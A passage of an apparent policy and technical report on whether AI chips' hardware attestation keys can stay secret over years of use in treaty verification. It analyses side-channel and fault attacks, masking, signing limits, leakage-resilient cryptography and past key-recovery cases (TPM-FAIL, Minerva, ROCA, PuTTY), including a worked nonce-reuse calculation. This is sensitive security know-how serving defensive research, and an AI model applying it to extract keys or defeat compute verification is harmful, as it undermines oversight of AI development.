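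If existing chips are not good enough, Scher and Thiergart expect better ones to take at least two years, including extensive testing and time for the parties to satisfy themselves that nobody has built in a back door. Replacing most of the existing stock would then take more than a year. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work, and Ansari cites the same researchers as estimating that the hardware would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Together, those estimates add up to between five and a half and eight years from the start of serious work, longer than the three-year service life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for a chip.

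CNAS agrees that chip makers do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security hardware of today's AI chips. Such a prize would help replace general doubts about the hardware with specific findings.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect states to be able to get around on-chip checks until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. Part of the problem is that rival states don't trust each other's suppliers. Researchers still need to find a way to confirm that a scanned chip's circuit matches its published design, and to develop thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure startup and tamper-proofing. Chip makers would then have to adopt those designs, and owners might have to replace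 insecure chips.

Despite their doubts about on-chip checks, Baker and colleagues think these could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. They have similar doubts about monitoring devices outside the chip, although some of those could be fitted to existing hardware. They propose combining six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblowers and national intelligence, so that a stolen key would defeat only some of them. Their working paper draws on literature, original analysis and 18 expert interviews. They note that many of the technologies are still unbuilt or have never been stress-tested, so the paper cannot establish how much effort an actual extraction would take.

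### Expert verdicts on better designs

Ansari is more hopeful because the survey sets a lower standard. Protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and ensure that later inspections can detect attacks by states. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which watches for signs of cheating but cannot make it physically impossible. Inspectors could look for damage, cut open sample chips or check a register for inconsistencies.

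This is a sensible standard for invasive attacks, but it depends on the attack leaving evidence. Ansari considers side-channel attacks on small cryptographic circuits feasible with commercially available equipment. If a state can measure a chip's emissions without altering the chip, cutting it open afterwards will reveal no evidence of the attack. The survey draws on published literature and contains no tests of its own, so its conclusion depends on the evidence about whether cheap attacks can leave no trace. CNAS is more cautious and presents tamper evidence as a feasible next step toward chips that need fewer inspections.

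Petrie expects the next generation of AI chips to be capable of much stronger protection, largely because they will have so many security blocks. Disturbing the voltage at the right moment is usually unreliable even against one circuit, and the most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the smallest features of modern chips. However, Petrie has published a design on paper and does not report building or attacking a chip.

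Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers had added defences against side-channel and fault attacks. The main design does not need the side-channel defences, because a block that only checks signatures holds no secret. It would still need protection against faults, and the back-up designs that store secrets would need both. Petrie's confidence comes largely from keeping secrets off the chip, so it is little evidence on whether a chip can keep a device key secret for years.

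The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal, by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, would place an additional processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if it detects an intrusion. As Ansari quotes them, the four are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". They also say that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that high physical security could take several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version fitted to existing chips would take less time, with one to two years for development and another year for production and installation. They expect this to be quicker because the extra processor can be simpler and much slower than an AI chip. The claim of feasibility is an engineering forecast, and confirming it would require an enclosure that survives attempts to open it.

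Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to AI chips that two rival states could both trust, mainly because nobody can prove the absence of a back door. In one experiment, researchers hid a malicious change by altering only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable attacker is unlikely in the near future, if ever.

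Back doors are a separate concern from theft. Even if a chip's owner could never extract its key, the chip would be useless for a treaty if one government suspected the manufacturer of keeping a copy. Better protection against side-channel attacks would not remove that suspicion. The history of nuclear verification is evidence that such trust is hard to establish, but it is little help in estimating how long it takes to extract a key from an H100.

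In Cankaya's alternative, network taps copy the AI servers' traffic and send signed hashes of it to the verifier. Each side later re-runs random samples of the work on computers it trusts, and the two sides compare results. They need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that duplicate the light in a fibre. The system still uses signing keys but doesn't rely on them alone, because people, cameras or sensors guard the taps and both sides check what the taps send. Cankaya describes the paper as a working draft and invites corrections.

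## Theory: how leakage adds up over a key's life

Keeping an AI chip for five years helps its owner attack the key in three ways. He can collect more observations of the chip using its key, researchers may find better methods of attack, and the signature algorithm may become easier to break. He has little control over the pace of research. Observations accumulate only as fast as the chip uses its key, but he may be able to make the chip use it far more often than the regulator does.

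### How many measurements an attack needs

A side-channel attack usually has to pick out a faint signal. When a chip multiplies a known number by a secret one, its power use depends slightly on the secret and much more on everything else the chip is doing. Averaging *N* measurements leaves the secret-dependent part unchanged and shrinks the random part by a factor of √*N*. An attacker therefore needs roughly

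*N ≈ c / SNR*

measurements. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the secret-dependent part divided by the variance of the rest. The constant *c* depends on how many candidates the attacker must tell apart and how certain he wants to be. The formula holds when the SNR is well below one. If a designer halves the strength of the signal, its variance falls to a quarter and the attacker needs four times as many measurements.

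*Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis* (Standaert, 2016) gives the relation as *N ≈ c/ρ²*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the power use the attacker measures and what he predicts for the correct key. If his predictions are accurate, *ρ²* equals SNR/(1 + SNR), which nearly equals the SNR when the SNR is low.

The attacker can recover the key in small pieces, such as one byte at a time. For each byte, he predicts the power use for all 256 possible values and keeps the value that best fits the measurements. For a 128-bit key, this means testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸.

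Noise alone is a poor defence, as Standaert shows with circuits for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. In his example, an attacker can recover a key byte after 10 measurements of a circuit that processes 8 bits at a time. In a 32-bit circuit, the activity of the other 24 bits adds noise, so the attacker needs 40 measurements, and a 128-bit circuit raises this to 160. But the 32-bit circuit costs about four times as much as the 8-bit one. The attacker can also remove some of the noise by guessing more bits at once, which takes more computing but fewer measurements.

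An attacker can combine measurements from every ECDSA signature a chip makes with the same key, because each signature multiplies the private key *d*, which never changes, by a public number *r*. The nonce *k* changes every time, so he can't average measurements of it, but small leaks about many different nonces can still add up, as experiments on security modules have shown. He can stop measuring once he has narrowed the key down to a billion candidates, because he can then compute the public key for each one and compare it with the chip's certificate.

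### The rate of signing

Suppose an attack needs 40,000 signatures. If the chip signs one attestation an hour, the owner has to wait about 4.6 years, nearly all of the five years he keeps the chip. If he can make it sign ten challenges a second, he needs only about 67 minutes, even though the chip leaks just as little per signature.

A limit on how often a chip signs can therefore matter more than how long the chip is in service. A chip limited to one signature an hour would produce about 52,600 in six years. That is still more than the attack needs, but a limit of four a day would reduce the six-year total to about 8,800. Such a limit would hardly affect a regulator who wants one attestation a day, as in Nvidia's monitoring service.

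The chip itself has to enforce the limit, because the owner controls everything around it. The count has to survive a loss of power, or he can clear it by restarting the chip. It also has to include operations that he interrupts before the signature is output, since the chip may already have leaked something by then. If the limit depends on time, he must not be able to speed up the clock.

The H100 does most of its signing with the attestation key and uses the device key to certify that key. This helps protect the device key, because the chip uses it much less. However, if the chip signs a new certificate at every full reset, the owner can force it to use the device key by resetting it repeatedly. At an assumed one minute per reset, he would have about 40,000 observations after 28 days. A limit on attestations would not stop him unless it also covered the certificates.

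In a lecture at Graz University of Technology, Nagpal (2024) describes an extreme version of this approach. The device uses each key for only two encryptions, one to protect data and one to generate the next key. The attacker then never has enough measurements under one key to tell the correct guess from the wrong ones. This scheme is harder to use with a device key, because the maker has already certified the key's public half.

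A limit does not stop an attack that needs only one or two observations. Some fault attacks work with a single faulty signature, and an attacker may also be able to compare the hundreds of similar steps within one signature. A strict limit also lets malicious software harm an honest owner by using up the chip's allowance, so that the chip cannot answer the regulator.

### Masking

Masking multiplies the number of measurements an attack needs. The chip splits each secret value *y* into *d* random shares, so that

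*y = y₁ ⊕ y₂ ⊕ … ⊕ y_d*,

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. (Here *d* is the number of shares, not the private key.) To hide a 1 in two shares, the chip picks a random bit as the first share and uses its opposite as the second. To hide a 0, it makes them equal. Either share alone is a coin toss, whatever the secret. The chip computes on the shares separately and draws new ones each time, so the attacker has to combine noisy measurements of all of them.

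Standaert gives a bound on the attacker's chance of success *P* after *m* measurements:

*P ≤ 1 − (1 − Iᵈ)ᵐ*.

Here *I* is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one measurement reveals about one share. For an even chance of success, the attacker needs at least about 0.69/*Iᵈ* measurements. If *I* is 0.01 bits, each extra share multiplies the minimum by 100:

| Shares | Minimum measurements for an even chance | At one an hour | At ten a second |
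|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 69 | 3 days | 7 seconds |
| 2 | 6,900 | 9.5 months | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 693,000 | 79 years | 19 hours |
| 4 | 69 million | 7,900 years | 80 days |
| 5 | 6.9 billion | 790,000 years | 22 years |

With three shares, a chip limited to one signature an hour is safe from this attack for its whole service life, while a chip without a limit could leak its key in a day. The table somewhat understates the risk, since Standaert puts the leakage of unprotected circuits above 0.01 bits.

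The overhead of masking grows roughly with the square of the number of shares, more slowly than the benefit. To multiply two values with three shares each, the chip has to compute nine partial products and mix in fresh random numbers.

Standaert's lecture informally states a bound that Duc and colleagues first proposed as a conjecture. *A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound* (Masure, Rioul and Standaert, 2022) came close to proving it, and another group independently reached the same result. *Removing the Field Size Loss from Duc et al.'s Conjectured Bound* (2023) then tightened the result. The mathematics is well developed, but it rests on two assumptions about the hardware.

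The measurements of each share have to be noisy. If an attacker can read every share perfectly, *I* is at its maximum and one measurement is enough, however many shares there are. Multiplication makes the noise requirement harder to meet, because the chip uses each share several times and the attacker can measure it each time. The permitted leakage per share therefore shrinks as the number of shares grows.

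The shares also have to leak independently, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a memory cell holds *y₁* and the chip overwrites it with *y₂*. The power this takes depends on which bits change, and those are given by *y₁ ⊕ y₂*, which in a design with two shares is the secret itself. Signals that arrive at slightly different moments can also briefly mix shares. If two of three shares leak together, the design may offer little more protection than one with two shares, and the minimum in the table falls from 693,000 to 6,900. A small dependence does less damage, but the proof no longer guarantees the result.

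### A total for life, or a limit per period

Masking proofs make assumptions about how a chip leaks. Some cryptographers have tried to assume only a limit on how much it leaks. In the bounded-leakage model, introduced by Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, the attacker may choose what to learn about the secret key, up to a fixed number of bits over the key's life.

If 40,000 signatures are enough to reveal a 384-bit key, each one reveals about 0.01 bits of it on average. A scheme that tolerated the loss of half the key would be guaranteed secure for the first 20,000 signatures. A chip would make that many in 2.3 years at one an hour, or in 33 minutes at ten a second. ECDSA has no such guarantee, but the example shows why the model is weak for a chip that stays in service for years, since a chip that keeps signing will eventually exceed any fixed limit on total leakage.

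In the continual-leakage model, the limit applies to each period instead. In a key refresh at the end of each period, the device replaces its secret key with a new one that matches the same public key, and erases the old one. The attacker can keep learning about the key forever, as long as he doesn't learn too much in any one period. If the device in the example refreshed its key every 1,000 signatures, it would leak only about 10 bits per period. Over five years at ten signatures a second, it would leak some 15 million bits in total without reaching the limit in any period.

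Two groups showed in 2010 that this is possible. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, by Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, presents signature schemes that stay secure when up to about half of the secret key leaks per period, or about a third under a weaker mathematical assumption. The device needs only fresh random numbers to refresh its key, and verifiers don't need to know that it has. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, by Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues, presents encryption schemes that tolerate leakage of nearly half of the secret memory per period, or nearly all of it under a stronger assumption, and derives signature schemes from them.

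Ordinary ECDSA can't achieve this, because each public key has only one private key. The chip could store that key as two random parts that add up to it, and choose new parts every hour. But the model lets the attacker ask for any fact about the chip's memory, including one bit of the sum. He could ask for a different bit each hour and have all 384 after 16 days. A real probe can't measure the bits of the sum so conveniently, so choosing new parts may still help in practice. To get the full guarantee, a scheme needs many private keys for each public key.

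Dodis and colleagues use this freedom in their proof. Their scheme has two kinds of secret key, which they call good and bad. Both match the public key, but real devices contain only good ones. Someone who can make good keys can't make a bad one, and vice versa. An attacker who learns only a limited amount about a key can't tell which kind it is.

Now suppose that an attacker who has observed many periods can produce a valid key of his own. It must be a good key, because he has seen only good ones. Suppose we then replace the device's key with a bad one in the first period, then in the second, and so on. He can't notice any single replacement, so he should still produce a good key at the end. But by then he has seen only bad keys, from which he should be unable to make a good one. This contradiction shows that no such attacker exists, however many periods he observes.

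### Where real chips may differ from the model

Brakerski and colleagues assume that the device can completely erase its old keys. Otherwise, an attacker could keep learning about the first key until he had all of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *Recommendation for Key Management* that simple deletion may not remove every trace of a key, and that keys stored in memory for a long time can become "burned in". The problem is worse for a device key stored in fuses, because the chip cannot replace it. Even if the chip derives fresh keys from a fused secret, an attacker can collect leakage about the secret itself.

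The limit per period is also an assumption about the attacker, and the mathematics does not guarantee that it holds. If the chip refreshes its key once a day, an owner who requests ten signatures a second gets 864,000 a day, more than 20 times what the example attack needs. Refreshing the key after a set number of uses would be safer, but the owner might still cut the power just before each refresh or restore an old copy of the chip's memory.

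Refreshing a key can also leak information. The main schemes of Brakerski and colleagues tolerate only a small amount of leakage during each refresh, and this amount grows with the logarithm of the security parameter (a measure of the scheme's strength). Their basic signature scheme protects against leaks from the key, but needs further assumptions to protect against leaks from the random numbers used in signing. In ECDSA, an attacker may target this random number, called a nonce, because a single leaked nonce reveals the key.

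Counting leaked bits is harder in practice than in theory. One recording of a chip's power use can take up megabytes, far more than a 48-byte key, but almost all of that data is irrelevant to the key. Brakerski and colleagues extend their results to a more suitable measure, the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the key after the leakage. An engineer would still have to estimate that uncertainty for attackers with better equipment than the engineer has.

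Both papers consider an attacker who observes the chip, but an owner can also disturb it. For example, the owner could make its random number generator repeat its output, and the refreshed key would then no longer be fresh. The theory shows that a long life does not by itself expose a key, but this result applies only to chips built around a different scheme from ECDSA, which the H100 uses. Practical designs for renewing keys have to meet the same conditions.

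### Better methods and class breaks

Better measurement techniques help attackers against every chip already in service. Masking amplifies the improvement, just as it amplifies noise. Suppose a new probe reveals four times as much information per share. The attacker needs a quarter as many measurements against an unprotected chip, but only 1/64 as many against a chip masked with three shares, or about 11,000 instead of 693,000. At ten measurements a second, the attack on the masked chip takes 18 minutes instead of 19 hours.

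New analysis methods can also be applied to old recordings. An owner who has recorded a chip's hourly signatures for 14 months has about 10,000 recordings. If somebody then publishes a method that needs 10,000 instead of 40,000, the owner can get the key as soon as he runs the analysis.

The owner can also practise on one chip before attacking another. Standaert distinguishes attacks that assume a simple model of a chip's leakage from profiled attacks, in which the attacker first learns how the chip leaks by measuring a similar device. Only profiled attacks are guaranteed to succeed against any device that leaks, given enough measurements. To build a profile, the owner usually needs a chip whose key he knows or can choose. He may then be able to use the profile on every chip of the same design.

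Suppose the chance of a class break is 10 percent each year. The chance that the design is still secure after *t* years is then 0.9ᵗ, which is 99.8 percent after a week and 59 percent after five years. The same hardware could therefore be adequate for a week-long inspection but a poor choice for a five-year treaty.

The 10 percent yearly risk is hypothetical, but it shows how hard it is for a design to last through a long deployment. A design needs a yearly risk of about 1 percent to have a 95 percent chance of lasting five years. If a verifier relies on three independent designs at once, each with a 10 percent yearly risk, the chance that all three last five years is about 21 percent. The yearly risk may also rise as attack methods improve, or fall if skilled teams keep testing a design and find nothing.

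A class break, if one occurs, makes every chip of the design cheap to attack at the same time, so the 59 percent does not mean that 59 out of every 100 chips keep their secrets.

If an attacker has to repeat the work for each chip, he can extract keys only gradually. If extracting a key takes 100 hours on a special rig, an owner with 10,000 chips and ten rigs would need 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, to extract every key. After five years he would have about 4,400. That is much better for the verifier than a class break, but still gives the owner many more keys than he needs to bridge two clusters.

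He could also buy more rigs. A hundred of them would finish the job in 14 months. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $10 million, or 1 percent of the cost of the billion-dollar project that Petrie's off-switches are meant to stop. If he has to take each chip out of service for the 100 hours, a verifier who expects hourly attestations would notice the gap.

A limit on how often a chip signs makes rigs much less productive. If the attack needs 40,000 signatures and the chip makes one an hour, each chip occupies a rig for 4.6 years, and ten rigs yield ten keys in that time. The limit loses this advantage against an output-observation attack, which needs no rig because it uses only what a chip emits in normal use, such as its signatures and the time it takes to answer. The owner can record the output of all 10,000 chips at once and compute every key after 4.6 years.

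### When the algorithm ages

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute an elliptic-curve private key from its public key, without any measurements or signatures. Chips reveal their public keys in their certificates, so even perfect protection against leakage would not prevent this attack.

The attacker would probably start with the maker's keys, because breaking the key with which Nvidia certifies its chips would take one computation, while breaking 10,000 device keys would take 10,000. Nvidia could move its own keys to a new algorithm, and verifiers could update their software, but the device key in an H100's fuses would still be an elliptic-curve key.

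A maker typically fixes the public key that a chip uses to check firmware, or a hash of that key, in the silicon so that nobody, including the chip's owner, can replace it. If the key belongs to an algorithm that quantum computers can break, an attacker could sign his own firmware and every chip of that design would accept it. The maker can't fix this with a software update if the chip's permanent circuits and code support only the old algorithm.

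Nobody knows when such a quantum computer will exist, but chips can stay in service long enough for the date to matter. If a maker finishes a design in 2027 and sells the chip in 2028, and the chip runs for six years, the algorithm has to remain secure until 2034. A quantum computer built in 2034 could forge new answers, but it could not change those a verifier had received and stored in 2028.

Quantum-resistant replacements are available for new chips. The draft of NIST's next key-management guidance (Barker and Barker, 2025) now covers the algorithms in three federal standards, two of which are for signatures. But engineers have had less time to test implementations of these algorithms for side-channel leaks, so chips that use them may at first be easier to attack with a probe.

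### How long NIST would keep a signing key

NIST's 2020 guidance recommends using a private signature key for at most about one to three years, and a private authentication key, which proves its holder's identity, for at most one or two years. An attestation key that signs challenges is closer to an authentication key, while a device key that certifies another key is closer to a signature key. A device key used for six years is used for at least twice as long as NIST recommends.

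The draft revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) gives the same periods for signature and authentication keys. NIST explains that these periods depend more on how well an organisation controls access to its keys than on the strength of the algorithms. It prefers one year to two mainly because an unauthorised person is more likely to gain access within two. The suspected attacker of an AI chip has physical access from the day of delivery, which is a reason to want a shorter period than NIST's if the key can be replaced.

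How long a key should be used also depends on how much data it handles. NIST recommends about a day or a week for a key that encrypts large amounts of data in a short time, but up to two years for one that encrypts little. The draft adds that limits based on the number of uses may differ from those based on time. It doesn't give a signature limit for attestation keys, and the right limit would depend on how much the particular chip leaks.

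NIST calls its periods rough guidelines and allows for exceptions. If replacing keys is very expensive, NIST accepts that an organisation may pay for stronger protection and use the same keys for longer. It also warns that frequent replacement can create risks, especially if people handle the keys. A chip maker could use both points to defend a permanent device key, provided the hardware around the key is strong enough to justify the longer period.

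NIST also requires the holder to destroy a private signature key at the end of its period. A chip could do this by programming all of its unprogrammed fuses, which would overwrite the key with ones. The chip would then have no identity to attest with. The regulator would also have to rely on the owner to let the chip destroy its key.

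## Experiments that recover keys from a module's outputs

An output-observation attack recovers a module's private key from its public keys, its signatures or the time it takes to answer. The owner of an AI chip can observe all of these because every challenge and answer passes through the owner's computers. Researchers have recovered keys this way from several security modules, including one whose certificate covered timing attacks.

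### A repeated signature nonce

The simplest case is a signer that uses the same signature nonce twice. Multiplying the ECDSA equation by the nonce *k* gives

*s·k = h + r·d mod n*.

If the signer uses the same *k* for two messages, the attacker has two equations for two unknowns, *k* and the private key *d*. He can easily tell this has happened because *r*, which depends only on *k*, is the same in both signatures.

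Suppose *n* is 23, so that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. Both signatures have *r* = 3. The message values *h* are 10 and 4, and the signatures *s* are 20 and 5:

20*k* = 10 + 3*d* mod 23

5*k* = 4 + 3*d* mod 23

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the key and leaves 15*k* = 6 mod 23. The solution is *k* = 5, because 15 × 5 = 75, which is 6 more than 3 × 23. Putting this into the first equation gives 100 = 10 + 3*d* mod 23. Since 100 equals 8 mod 23, 3*d* must be −2, which equals 21 mod 23, so *d* = 7.

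The calculation is just as short with 384-bit numbers. *Minerva*, by Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, gives the PlayStation 3 as an example. The console's programs carried signatures made with a fixed nonce, so two signatures were enough to compute the private signing key.

### The hidden number problem

The attacker can also recover the key when every nonce is different, if he knows a little about each one. Suppose he knows the signer's nonces are never larger than 5. The first signature above can be rearranged to *k* = 12 − *d* mod 23, so *d* must be between 7 and 11. Another signature, with a different nonce, has *h* = 21, *r* = 8 and *s* = 2, which gives *k* = 22 + 4*d* mod 23. Keys of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 would give nonces of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 respectively. Only 4 is small enough, so the key is 7.

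Cryptographers call this the hidden number problem. Boneh and Venkatesan posed it in 1996 to show that certain shared secrets are hard to compute, and others later used it to attack signatures.

A real key has too many possible values to try them all, so attackers use a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They build it from the published parts of the signatures so that one point's coordinates are the secret nonces and a scaled copy of the key. If the nonces are small, this point is unusually close to the origin, and standard algorithms can find it.

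If the attacker knows *l* bits of each nonce, he needs at least about

*N = (key length) / l*

signatures. With four known bits per nonce, a 256-bit key takes at least 64. Römer and Seifert, in *Information Leakage Attacks against Smart Card Implementations*, an early paper by two researchers at the chip maker Infineon, put the requirement at 12 known bits per signature with an ideal lattice algorithm. Later attacks managed with fewer. For very small leaks there is another method, due to Bleichenbacher, which tolerates more errors but needs far more signatures.

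Even a perfect random number generator produces some small nonces. One in 16 starts with four zero bits, and one in 256 with eight. The attacker only needs to identify the signatures made with small nonces, and the signing time can reveal them.

### TPM-FAIL

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security module, found in most modern PCs, that stores keys and can attest to the software the machine started with. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed how long TPMs took to produce signatures on eight computers. Five used Intel's version, which runs as firmware on a small separate processor, and three used dedicated chips from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton.

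The Intel and STMicroelectronics modules signed faster when the nonce began with zeros. The STMicroelectronics chip appeared to process the nonce one bit at a time and to skip the leading zeros, which saved roughly a tenth of a millisecond per bit. Intel's firmware worked in blocks of four bits, so its signing times fell into distinct groups. Signing times on Infineon's chip also varied, but the researchers found no way to exploit this. Nuvoton's chip took the same time for every ECDSA signature.

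The researchers first timed a module whose key they knew, to learn how signing time depended on the nonce. They then collected signatures from the target and kept the ones it had produced quickly. Finally, they ran the lattice calculation, which took about a minute at most in the attacks with precise timings, and checked the result against the public key. The attack also worked on keys that the Intel and STMicroelectronics modules had generated internally and never released.

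On Intel's module, 78 signatures whose nonces began with four zero bits were enough to recover the key in 92 percent of attempts. That is not far above the minimum of 64 signatures. Only one nonce in 16 begins this way, so the module had to make about 1,248 signatures to produce those 78. With eight leading zero bits, 35 signatures were enough, but the module had to make almost 9,000 to produce them.

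| Module and signature scheme | Attacker's access | Signatures | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, ECDSA | Administrator of the computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel, Schnorr | Administrator | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Intel, ECDSA | Ordinary user | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel, ECDSA | Client on the same local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics, ECDSA | Administrator | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

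The network attack targeted a server for a virtual private network (VPN). The attacker's computer, which needed no account on the server, repeatedly opened a connection, waited for the signature that proved the server's identity, and dropped the connection. A busier or more distant network would have added noise to the timings. An AI chip's owner has the administrator's position, which is the easiest to attack from. The experiment on Schnorr signatures also closely resembles the owner's situation. In it, Moghimi and colleagues timed the TPM's own attestation command.

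The STMicroelectronics chip had certificates under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic modules, and under the international Common Criteria scheme at level EAL4+. The Common Criteria certificate explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks.

Intel learned of the flaw in February 2019 and released a firmware update that November. Moghimi and colleagues tested a corrected version of STMicroelectronics' product, which the company supplied, and found that it resisted the attack. They recommend replacing a vulnerable TPM if it cannot be patched. A patch doesn't protect a key whose signatures and timings an attacker has already recorded, so the owner of an affected TPM would also need new keys.

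### Minerva

Jančár and colleagues examined 13 software libraries and four families of smart cards, and found the same kind of leak in five of the libraries and in the Athena IDProtect card. One of the five libraries probably leaked too little to exploit. To attack the card, an attacker must be able to request signatures from it and time them. According to Cyware, the original attack took 11,000 signatures and about 30 minutes, with an off-the-shelf card reader.

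The researchers then developed two methods that still work if the attacker has misjudged some of the nonces. These reduced the number of signatures needed to 2,100. The card takes about 0.15 seconds per signature, so collecting them takes a little over five minutes.

They also applied the new methods to the TPM-FAIL recordings and needed about 900 signatures instead of 40,000. Better mathematics alone would have made a signing limit that looked safe in 2019 inadequate. At one signature an hour, collecting enough would take 38 days instead of 4.6 years. Even at one a day, the rate of Nvidia's monitoring service, it would take two and a half years, which is within a chip's service life. These recordings were precise, and noisier timings would require more signatures.

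The Athena card and the Atmel chip inside it had both been certified. The chip's cryptographic library had fast functions and secure ones, and its certification document warned against using the fast ones on secret data. Jančár and colleagues think the card's software probably used the fast ones anyway, which would explain how the flaw survived certification. If so, the chip maker had documented the danger correctly, and another company made the error when it built a product around the chip.

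The cards already in use remained vulnerable because updates to such cards are often almost impossible to deploy. NXP, which had taken over Athena, told the researchers that no new products used the code.

### ROCA

The attacks on TPMs and smart cards needed signatures and timings, but a flaw in Infineon's key generation, known as ROCA, let anyone compute a private key from the public key alone.

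It affected RSA, an older system whose public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. If the primes are random and large enough, nobody can feasibly compute them from *N*. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, studied large numbers of keys from Infineon's chips and discovered that every prime had the form

*p = u·M + (65537ᵛ mod M)*,

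where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes and is the same for all keys of similar length. Only *u* and *v* differ from one prime to another. In a 512-bit key, each prime should have had close to 256 bits of randomness but had only 99. Infineon probably chose this form because it makes key generation faster.

Coppersmith had shown how to compute a prime factor of *N* from half of the factor's bits. A correct guess of *v* reveals much more than half of the bits of *p*, but *v* has far too many possible values to try. The researchers therefore replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it. A correct guess then reveals just over half of the bits, which is still enough, and there are far fewer values to try.

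*ROCA* (2017), published by the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University, puts the worst-case cost of recovering a key on rented computers at $76 for 1,024 bits and about $40,000 for 2,048 bits. The average cost is half that. A 2,048-bit key takes up to 141 years on one processor core, but the work divides easily, so 1,000 cores would finish in less than two months. The researchers broke randomly chosen 1,024-bit keys in full. For 2,048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys, broke the 24 that required the fewest guesses, and extrapolated from the running times.

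Even after a class break, extracting the key from each chip can still cost money. If 10,000 AI chips had 2,048-bit keys with this flaw, an owner would pay about $200 million to extract all of them on rented computers. Nemec and colleagues estimate that electricity alone would cost at most $944 per key, and the average would be about half that. An owner who already had enough computers could therefore extract all 10,000 keys for less than $5 million.

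The library was part of products certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria level EAL5+, a higher level than the STMicroelectronics chip's. It had been in use since at least 2012, five years before the discovery. CRoCS had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by the time it announced the flaw.

Infineon and its customers released updates, but these fixed only the generation of new keys. Estonia blocked the affected identity cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates nationwide, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). TPMs were harder to repair because each contains an endorsement key that the manufacturer installs permanently, much like an AI chip's device key. Nemec and colleagues warn that an attacker who computes this key can certify keys created outside the TPM as if they came from inside it. Replacing the chip alone is impractical, so organisations had to replace whole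 laptops.

The mistake did not affect elliptic-curve keys, which the H100 uses, even on the same Infineon chips. But a similar mistake in generating device keys would be especially hard to correct, because those keys are permanent.

### PuTTY and a nine-signature attack

PuTTY, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, had a nonce flaw that could be exploited without timing measurements. With keys on the 521-bit curve P-521, the first nine bits of every nonce were zero. Bäumer (2024), in *CVE-2024-31497*, reported that about 60 signatures were enough to compute the key. The minimum is 58, which is the key's 521 bits divided by the nine known bits per signature, rounded up.

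A malicious server could collect the signatures from users who logged in to it, but an eavesdropper could not, because PuTTY encrypts them before sending them. Some users had also published theirs in signed software changes on sites such as GitHub. PuTTY is ordinary software, not a sealed module. Version 0.81 corrected the nonces, but Bäumer advised users to revoke every P-521 key they had used with an affected version, because attackers could still recover those keys from the old signatures.

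Some of Intel's firmware TPMs had a similar but more serious defect. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) examined TPMs from several makers, and its published code recovers a private key from only nine signatures made by certain Intel versions. If the key has 256 bits, each signature must reveal at least 28 of them on average.

In the talk *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, Svenda (2025) attributed this to fixed bits in the nonces. The flaw has no entry in the public vulnerability database because the product counts as outdated, so an organisation that checks its hardware against the database would not find it. Svenda also lists an ECDSA timing leak that STMicroelectronics itself found in another product line in 2021, two years after TPM-FAIL.

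### Countermeasures and their side effects

**Deterministic nonces.** The signer can compute each nonce from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random. Different messages then get different nonces even if the random number generator fails. PuTTY already did this, but its method was flawed. According to LRQA's *Flaw in PuTTY P-521 ECDSA signature generation leaks SSH private keys*, the developers reused older code that derived the nonce from a 512-bit hash. The curve needed 521 bits, so nine bits of every nonce were always zero.

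Generating nonces deterministically doesn't stop timing leaks, even when done correctly, and can make them easier to exploit. Signing the same message twice repeats the nonce, so an attacker can average his measurements of it. An AI chip's owner could try this by sending the same challenge repeatedly, unless the chip adds its own fresh random number to each report.

Deterministic signing also allows a fault attack. The attacker has the chip sign the same message twice and disturbs the second signature so that its *r* is wrong. If the nonce *k* is unchanged, he again has two equations with two unknowns. Computing the nonce from fresh randomness as well as the key and the message avoids both problems, as long as the attacker doesn't control the randomness.

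**Constant-time code.** Programmers can make a module take the same time for every nonce, but they often get this wrong. The software library libgcrypt still leaked after its developers had made the number of steps constant, because the steps for leading zeros used a special value that the code processed faster. Jančár and colleagues recommend formulas that treat all values alike, although these take about 1.4 times as long.

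They also recommend a second defence that takes almost no extra computation. Adding *n* to the nonce doesn't change *r* or *s*, so the signer can add *n* once or twice to make every nonce the same length. In the example with *n* = 23, nonces of 5 and 12 become 51 and 35, which both have six binary digits.

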